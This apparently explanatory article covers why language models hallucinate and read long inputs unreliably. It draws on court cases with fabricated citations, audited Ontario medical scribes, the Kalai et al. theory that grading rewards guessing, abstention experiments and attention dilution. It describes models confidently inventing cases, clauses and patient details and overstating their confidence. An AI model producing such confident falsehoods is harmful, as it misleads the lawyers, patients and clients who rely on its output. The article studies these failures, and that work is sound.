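# Hallucination and Prompt Sensitivity in Long-Context Language Models, and What Retrieval Grounding Does About Them

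## The systems, the errors and the settings where they matter

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next in the text it has so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, summarise documents and draft anything from emails to court papers. The results are fluent on almost any subject, but they also contain false statements, can change when someone rewords the question, and are less reliable in some fields than in others. Developers have tried to reduce these failures with better instructions, searches that give the model source text, and further training.

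### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose the input ends with "The notice period is". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds. Many current models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and they produce that working the same way. The basic loop doesn't look up facts, although developers can attach a search tool that does.

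Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, then the probability of token i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. If the model gives "90" a probability of 60%, "30" a probability of 30% and "60" the remaining 10% at T = 1, these become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. Close to zero, the software picks the top token almost every time. Users sometimes lower the temperature to reduce errors. This makes answers more repeatable, including wrong answers when the top token is the wrong number.

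At each step, the model works from its weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and the text in its context window. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, including instructions, documents and conversation. Windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens are now common. An input counts as long if it has at least about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, which is about the length of a thick contract with its schedules.

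A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, train it further or study its internal workings. Users can access the models behind ChatGPT only through the service of their developer, OpenAI. This matters for evidence because researchers can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model years later, while a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time.

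Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means searching a collection for relevant text, putting the retrieved passages into the context window with the question, and having the model answer from them. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on chosen examples or rewards. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to every later question.

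### What counts as an error

A hallucination is a confident statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support. Factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the supplied text) are separate standards, so an answer can meet one and fail the other.

In an invented example, Harrow Foods rents warehouse space under an agreement of 28 clauses and several schedules, governed by English law. Clause 14 lets Harrow leave on 90 days' written notice. Under Schedule 4, forty pages later, a customer that leaves in the first two years must pay a fee of three months' charges. Harrow is in its first year, and its manager gives the whole document to a model and asks, "How can we leave early, and what would we owe?"

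| What the model writes | What the contract contains | The error |
|---|---|---|
| "Under clause 31 you may leave at once if your sales fall by a fifth." | There is no clause 31. | A fabricated clause |
| "Clause 14 lets you leave on 30 days' notice." | Clause 14 requires 90 days. | A real clause misreported |
| "You can leave on 90 days' written notice." The answer stops there. | Schedule 4 adds the fee. | A real clause missed |
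| "The owner cannot claim losses that it could reasonably have avoided." | No clause covers this. It is a general rule of English contract law. | A true statement the contract does not support |

The invented clause is a fabrication, a hallucination that makes up something that does not exist. Both it and the wrong notice period fail on factuality and faithfulness together. The answer that leaves out Schedule 4 is odder, since every word in it is correct. Strictly speaking it contains no hallucination at all, and it could still cost Harrow three months' charges. Extraction accuracy, which is how often a model correctly reports a fact that is present in its input, catches this error along with the misreported clause. (Some papers call that measure "grounding", which invites confusion with retrieval.)

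The sentence about avoidable losses is factual but unfaithful, because the contract contains no such clause. A manager who wanted general legal background might find it useful, but one who quotes it to the landlord as a term of the agreement will be mistaken. A model can also be faithful and wrong, for example if it repeats the contract's citation of a regulation that Parliament has since repealed.

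Published error rates also depend on whether researchers count statements or answers. If 100 answers have ten statements each, and 40 of the answers contain one hallucinated statement, then 4% of the statements are hallucinated (the claim-level rate) and 40% of the answers contain at least one hallucinated statement (the answer-level rate).

Three further terms describe how models behave across questions. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. The reply "The agreement does not say who insures the goods" is correct if the agreement leaves this out, but a failure if clause 9 specifies it. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the answer caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. For example, a model might answer "90 days" to "How much notice must we give?" but "30 days" to "What's our notice period?" Domain shift is a change in the error rate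 when the subject, the type of document or the type of user changes. A model that misreports 2% of warehouse clauses might misreport 10% of insurance exclusions.

Any of these errors can look like a correct answer. The 30-day answer reads as smoothly as the 90-day answer. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual paper in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argues that an authoritative style may encourage trust or shallow reading.

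### What the court record can show

The consequences of hallucination are unusually easy to see in law, because lawyers have to cite their sources, opponents have a motive to check them, and judges write down what they find. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers opposed a motion by citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers handed in copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

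The *Mata* summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, but many involve lawyers. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that district attorneys and even judges have been caught too.

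The kinds of error match those in the Harrow contract fairly closely. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53%, real cases misdescribed 26%, and false quotations 20%. Missed precedents are not among the categories, which is unsurprising, since an opponent can prove that a cited case does not exist far more easily than that a program overlooked a helpful one.

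Charlotin's database includes cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so the collection is only partly crowd-sourced. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get. The database misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge let pass without comment, so its total is a minimum for the number of incidents. Each country's count also depends partly on how open its courts are.

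The 2,334 cases also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. Stanford HAI's researchers tried to estimate something close to that number for four American state courts. They found that one AI detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. To calibrate the detectors, they compared Charlotin's cases, which certainly involved AI, with control filings. They then measured how many new complaints resembled the hallucinated filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. On that measure, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. This is a far better estimate than a raw detector score, but it covers complaints in only a handful of courts and does not measure how many of them contain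 an error.

The missing denominator makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Legal Reader described the problem as accelerating because the database showed 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Robert's worldwide figures fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports a fall in the second and third quarters. Both descriptions can be right if the peak came early in 2026. The count for the latest quarter will probably rise as older decisions come to light.

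Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he is calmer about the problem overall than the press coverage: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His explanation is plausible because AI use in law seems to be rising, so a falling count suggests a falling rate per filing. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. But lawyers may also be checking more, judges may have tired of writing about the errors, or invented cases may have given way to misdescribed ones, which are harder to catch. Legal research products with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.

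Fabricated academic references can become more common even as newer models invent them less often. The newest models almost never do so, according to an analysis covered by Nature and summarised in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models and some of them use old ones.

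### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

One case shows how false citations get into a court file and the harm they can do. In December 2024 two related companies, Flycatcher Corp. and Flycatcher Toys, sued a group of traders in federal court in Manhattan for trademark infringement and other wrongs. Steven Feldman, who represented one of the defendants, Affable Avenue, filed a brief on 20 June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the claims.

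Joel MacMull, the lawyer for a co-defendant, noticed the problem. Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that MacMull emailed Feldman two days later with a list of at least thirteen cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and tell the court. Feldman blamed his lost access to a legal database, asked MacMull to check a new draft for him, and falsely claimed to have told the court already. MacMull himself wrote to the judge on 26 June.

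Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His reply came a day late and discussed at length the scribes of Ashurbanipal's library. It also misattributed to the *Mata* decision a sentence from a law firm's web article about it. On 8 August, two weeks before a hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that relied on *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The volume and page numbers he gave lead to a criminal appeal and to a dispute over the sale of pets. He had meant a different *Himmelstein*, a decision of New York's highest court. The parties had cited it correctly in earlier papers, including on the pages of Flycatcher's brief that his own brief referred to.

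Feldman testified under oath at the hearing that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features, and had no time to go to a law library. He said he ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and "ran [the brief] through AI to check again." He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist.

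This case is only weak evidence that three rounds of AI review missed fourteen errors. The account of the three rounds comes from Feldman, whom Judge Failla largely disbelieved, and his own theory was that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla found that theory incoherent. She accepted only that AI had hallucinated the citations, and did not establish which program wrote them. If the reviews took place as Feldman described, they let the fake cases through. Either way, she held, he had broken the rule that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on.

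The judgment of 5 February 2026 rested more on Feldman's conduct than on the software. Failla could punish him on her own initiative only if she found subjective bad faith. She could infer it from conscious avoidance, meaning that he knew false citations were highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. She gave most weight to the repetition, since there were three faulty filings, two of them after the warnings began. She also considered the harm to the other parties, the failure to correct the errors and the likelihood of more. She struck out Affable's motion papers and entered default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. The amount of damages will be decided after the case against the other defendants is resolved. Failla wrote that she did not object to AI in legal research as such.

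The lawyer's errors led to a default judgment against his client, whose remedy now is presumably a malpractice suit, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) observed. On 9 October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work in exposing the citations. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by a tenth, mainly because Feldman practises alone and had limited means (National Law Review, 2026). She rejected his argument that the work had been unnecessary, since courts depend on opposing lawyers to find such errors.

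### Medical notes in Ontario

Outside the courts, there is often no opponent with a motive to check for errors. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that a study of nurse and doctor shortages, which the consultancy Deloitte wrote for a Canadian provincial government, cited several fake papers under the names of real researchers. A persistent reader can at least look up a reference, but an outsider has nothing to look up when checking a note of a private conversation between doctor and patient.

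AI scribes now draft such notes. They listen to the consultation, transcribe it and arrange it as a medical record, so faithfulness to what the two people said matters most. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 suppliers of these systems. The province's procurement tests had used two simulated consultations, and every supplier's system made at least one error. According to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026), nine fabricated patient information, twelve recorded something incorrectly, and seventeen missed key details about mental health. The fabrications included referrals for blood tests or therapy that nobody had made, and the recording errors included wrong names for prescribed drugs.

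These figures count suppliers that failed at least once across two conversations, so they do not give an error rate per note or per statement. Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, objected that the errors arose in testing and not in care. However, about 5,000 Ontario doctors use scribes, and the province had approved all 20 suppliers despite the results. Will Falk, a health consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), argued that the tests were several years old and that newer systems do better. This may well be true, but the audit's figures cannot confirm it or rule it out.

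Officials told reporters that they knew of no harm to patients and that doctors must review every note, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Review is probably less effective at catching omissions, which most of the systems made, than at catching invented details. A doctor who reads the draft an hour later has a fair chance of spotting a blood test she never ordered, but she will notice that a patient's remark about his mood is missing only if she remembers it.

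## Why language models state things that are false

A model can invent a court case even if every document in its training text was accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation. Some facts follow no learnable pattern, so a model that imitates its training text will get them wrong. These errors survive later training because most tests of language models reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature.

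"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in autumn.

### From writing text to judging it

The argument starts with base models, which have been trained to predict a large body of text but not yet fine-tuned. Kalai and colleagues showed how to use any text generator for a simpler task, telling valid text from invalid text, and proved that a generator that does this badly must also write errors.

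We can divide all plausible texts of some kind into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes entirely from V. In a test that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, half the items come from the same source as the training text and should be labeled "valid". The other half are picked at random from E and should be labeled "error". The model counts as labeling a text "valid" if its probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise.

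Write err for the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv for the share of test items it mislabels. The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof covers both ways of failing the test. If the model labels a false text "valid", it generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model can also label valid texts "error" because it gives them a low probability. A model that matches its training text must still generate low-probability texts about as often as they occur in that training text. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output this way, since there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the remaining low-probability texts it generates are errors.

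The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more possible errors than valid outputs. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in the training source. Ordinary training keeps δ small because, if there were a gap, scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down could improve the model's predictions.

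The bound can be close to the true error rate, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose that texts about a woman's birthday always give the date, but none of them are in the training data. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, and gives "I don't know" a probability of zero. It therefore labels every reply an error, including the two valid ones, which make up half the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

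The formula allows the model to abstain. But if half the texts about such birthdays say the date is unknown, a calibrated model abstains half the time and invents a date the other half. Adding statements that a date is unknown to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but for the woman above it no longer matches the texts, which always give the date. This raises δ to 1 and makes the right-hand side negative, so the bound no longer constrains the error rate.

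The theorem therefore allows for a fine-tuned model that never hallucinates, as long as the model departs from the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues accept this and hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. However, poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the framework, proves that hallucination follows from a weaker condition than the original one.

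Search can lower the bound on the error rate but doesn't remove it. If a search turns up an obituary with the woman's birthday, the model can tell the right date from the wrong ones, so err_iiv and the bound both fall. If the search finds nothing, neither changes. Search also doesn't help with errors that aren't caused by missing facts. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit between model and task, since the model processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

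### Facts that appear only once

The more facts a base model's training data leaves out, the more often the model will get questions it cannot answer. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate. In a collection of N birthday statements, the singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by N. It approximates the probability that the next statement from the same source would be about someone not already in the collection.

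If the singleton rate is 20%, then about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. It can only guess at those, and nearly every guess will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The singleton rate is used here to estimate the share of questions about unseen birthdays. The model may well have memorised a birthday that it saw only once, in a single obituary.

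The full bound is the singleton rate minus 2/|E|, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364, and N is the number of statements. The term with N allows for luck in the sample, and it can be large. With a million statements it subtracts about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is not far below the lowest achievable rate.

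The proof assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, and that each can be written in only one way. Birthdays fit these assumptions well. Country capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely support the link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

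The singleton rate explains little about why models invent references. Published work gets mentioned in CVs, web pages and other papers, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't refute the lower bound, since the actual error rate can be higher. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is simply a worse store of titles than a database, which may be right. The singleton rate presumably explains little about invented court decisions either, since lawyers cite real decisions repeatedly.

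### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning is supposed to remove errors that the base model makes. Developers judge the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the question and giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which simplifies to (p−t)/(1−t). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is greater than t.

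At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as two.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, its expected score is 0.6 from answering and zero from abstaining, so it should guess.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply earns 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can earn 5 or 6. Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, as results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate. The last column subtracts one point for each error.

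| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini makes more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues instructed both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. It had scored lower before because it declined to answer more questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

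They also tried a safeguard on four larger models. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The experiment shows the incentive to guess, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from benchmark scores.

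### Whether new scoring would be enough

A penalty can change a model's answers only if the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right and acts on that estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, about a similar rule, that an incentive does not supply the estimate. The evidence on whether current models meet these conditions is mostly discouraging.

In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

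Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Telling them to decide based on their own confidence made almost no difference. The researchers then used software to withhold any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. At penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, probably because their stated confidence was much higher than their accuracy.

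Smaller models may not use the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a possible reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Moon also supplied the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the models averaged 0.037.

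A model's confidence has some influence on whether it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, when given no confidence threshold, tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%. It abstained more when the researchers stated a higher threshold. A cut-off of 39% is much too low for a lawyer or a doctor, but it suggests that training might be able to build on this behaviour.

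All of these experiments give the rule to a model that has already been trained. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change so that developers have a reason to build models differently, so a poor response from today's models is weak evidence against their proposal. Training a model to follow such a rule may also be hard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier failures to make one model follow any threshold a user states. Outside benchmarks, users rarely state a threshold.

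### Inside the model

Grading might explain why a model learns to guess, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model when it guesses. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that push a model towards answering or abstaining. They studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the questions were unanswerable, either because they had no known answer or because the documents provided with them lacked the necessary information.

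A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

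If you pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models therefore contained a fair amount of information about which questions they could not answer, but they still answered about 30% of the unanswerable ones.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP block. They trained the gates to widen the gap in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions, then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They classed components as abstention-promoting if their gates stayed shut despite the pressure to open, and as commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close. Together, the two groups made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Commitment-promoting components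 tended to be in earlier layers. Abstention-promoting components tended to be in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the commitment that had built up.

The researchers then multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by factors of up to three. False commitments, meaning answers to unanswerable questions, fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. False abstentions, meaning refusals to answer answerable questions, rose by nearly the same amount, from 32.0% to 41.5%. The intervention therefore made the models more cautious but no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

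At amplification factors of ten and above, the rate of false commitments levelled off well above zero and was nearly the same at 100 as at 1,000. Each layer rescales the running total to a standard size, so past some point a larger multiplier has no further effect. By contrast, amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of ten reduced false abstentions almost to zero.

The labels don't fully describe what the components do. Removing the abstention-promoting components made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the commitment-promoting ones. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as the model losing its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

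Training a small classifier on the components' outputs to choose between answering and abstaining worked better than amplifying the components. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than the model's own margin. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the two kinds of question were equally common, these averages imply that false commitments fell only to about 24.5%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The classifier is useful, but it reduces hallucination only modestly. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the 30 days' notice in the Harrow contract.

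### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers hold that no amount of engineering can remove hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give several proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. In one, a diagonal argument, they list every model in some class and every possible input. They then define the "truth" for the first input as something other than the first model's answer, the truth for the second input as something other than the second model's answer, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input.

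The proof is valid, but it concerns a truth constructed so that every model on the list departs from it. It doesn't show that any of them must be wrong about birthdays, contracts or drug doses. Its definition of hallucination also covers every departure from the constructed truth, including a reply of "I don't know", which tells nobody anything false.

Another proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any language model must be wrong about infinitely many such cases. Their theorem, however, requires the model to output either 1 for "stops" or 0 for "runs forever". A model with a third option could answer the cases it can settle and abstain on the rest. They briefly mention this option, but treat a refusal as a different kind of failure because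 it shows that the model is incomplete.

They also argue that a model with a finite number of weights cannot store every arbitrary fact, so it must lose some. This is true, and probably the most relevant of the three arguments to everyday use, but losing a fact causes a hallucination only if the model answers anyway.

Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucinations are inevitable, giving the counterexample of a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also denies that hallucinations are inevitable, but says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Neither side expects a model to answer every question correctly, and they disagree largely over whether declining to answer counts as failing.

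The database is weak evidence that hallucination can be avoided, though, because hardly anyone would want to use it. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite a stronger challenge to that view, from work by Alkis Kalavasis and others and by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce part of the valid text. A legal assistant could avoid inventing anything, but it would then never give some correct answers.

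## Why models read long inputs less reliably

Harrow's contract contains everything the manager needs, so facts missing from the training data can't explain a wrong answer about it. Models still miss or misread text in their input, more often as the input grows. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) introduced a Stanford leaderboard for long inputs because a model that accepts hundreds of thousands of tokens may not use them well. The explanation starts with attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier text.

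### How attention thins out

For the token that the model is currently processing, each attention head computes a query, a list of numbers that works roughly like a search request. Every earlier token has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information the token can pass on. Comparing the query with the key of token j gives a score z_j, and the head turns the scores into weights:

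weight of token j = exp(z_j) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k)

This is the softmax function, which also turns a model's final scores into probabilities for the next token. The head's output is a weighted average of all the values.

The attention weights always add up to one, so each added token reduces the weight of the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and n irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then e^8 / (e^8 + n), where e^8 is about 2,981. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens the weight is about 75%, with 32,000 it is 8.5%, and with 200,000 it is 1.5%. The relevant token still has by far the highest score, but at the longer lengths nearly all of the head's output comes from irrelevant text. Researchers call this attention dilution.

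A bigger lead would compensate. To keep a weight of 75% among 200,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token would need a score of about 13.3. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that to guarantee a fixed weight, the lead must grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Each doubling of the input adds about 0.7 to the required lead.

The calculation leaves out a lot. A real model has many layers with many heads in each, so one head can give the relevant token little weight while another still gives it a high weight. Irrelevant tokens don't all score the same. Models also learn to put spare weight on the first few tokens of the input, known as attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) considers a case where a sink takes half the weight, which leaves only the other half for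 all the other tokens.

Developers can also sharpen attention as the input grows by multiplying every score by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the length. If the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is about 1.77 at 200,000. The relevant token's score then rises from 8 to about 14.1, which in theory raises its weight at 200,000 tokens from 1.5% to 87%. However, *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single factor cannot suit every head because heads differ in how much sharpening they need.

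Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a small model with 0.6 billion weights, which they trained to name the document in its input that best answers a query. With 500 documents, the right document's contribution to one attention layer was 91% as large as the layer's whole output. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the figure was 1%. The layer's whole output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of similar strength that came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

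On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the model named the right document 97% of the time in a collection of 500 and 0.5% of the time in a collection of 10,000. When the researchers let the later layers attend only to the 256 most promising documents, accuracy at 10,000 rose to 78.5%. This is good evidence that crowding caused the drop, but the model had trained on collections of exactly 256 documents, so the shortlist also returned it to a familiar size. Sharpening the attention scores more as the input got longer raised accuracy only to 56.8%. It increased the right document's share of the layer's attention from 0.18% to just 1.9% in a collection of 10,000.

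Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line bug in a code repository and showed models the same bug with between 5 and 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. The accuracy of their Qwen3 models fell sharply with length. Letting the models write out intermediate reasoning helped on short inputs but did very little on long ones. The model produces its reasoning with the same attention, so a reasoning token that gives the bug a weight of 1% can pass on very little about it. Changing the attention scores worked better. Brief extra training on the input at hand, which altered only the parameters that produce queries, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's results by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-document benchmarks.

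### Position in the input

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used evidence best when it was near the beginning or end of the input, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a matching U shape in attention, with higher weights at both ends whether or not the text there is relevant. The weights are high at the beginning because each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first few are visible to all the rest and make convenient attention sinks.

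Later models are less sensitive to position, at least on easy tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma inserted a sentence at 11 positions in inputs of eight lengths and asked a question that the sentence answered. Position made no notable difference. In another test, models had to copy a long run of one word with a single odd word in it, such as "apples" among thousands of repetitions of "apple". They placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning.

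Chroma sells retrieval software, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. But it published its code so that others can repeat the tests, and the basic pattern it found agrees with academic work. Its report gives most results as charts, so it is better evidence that accuracy falls than of how much it falls.

### Distractors and unfamiliar wording

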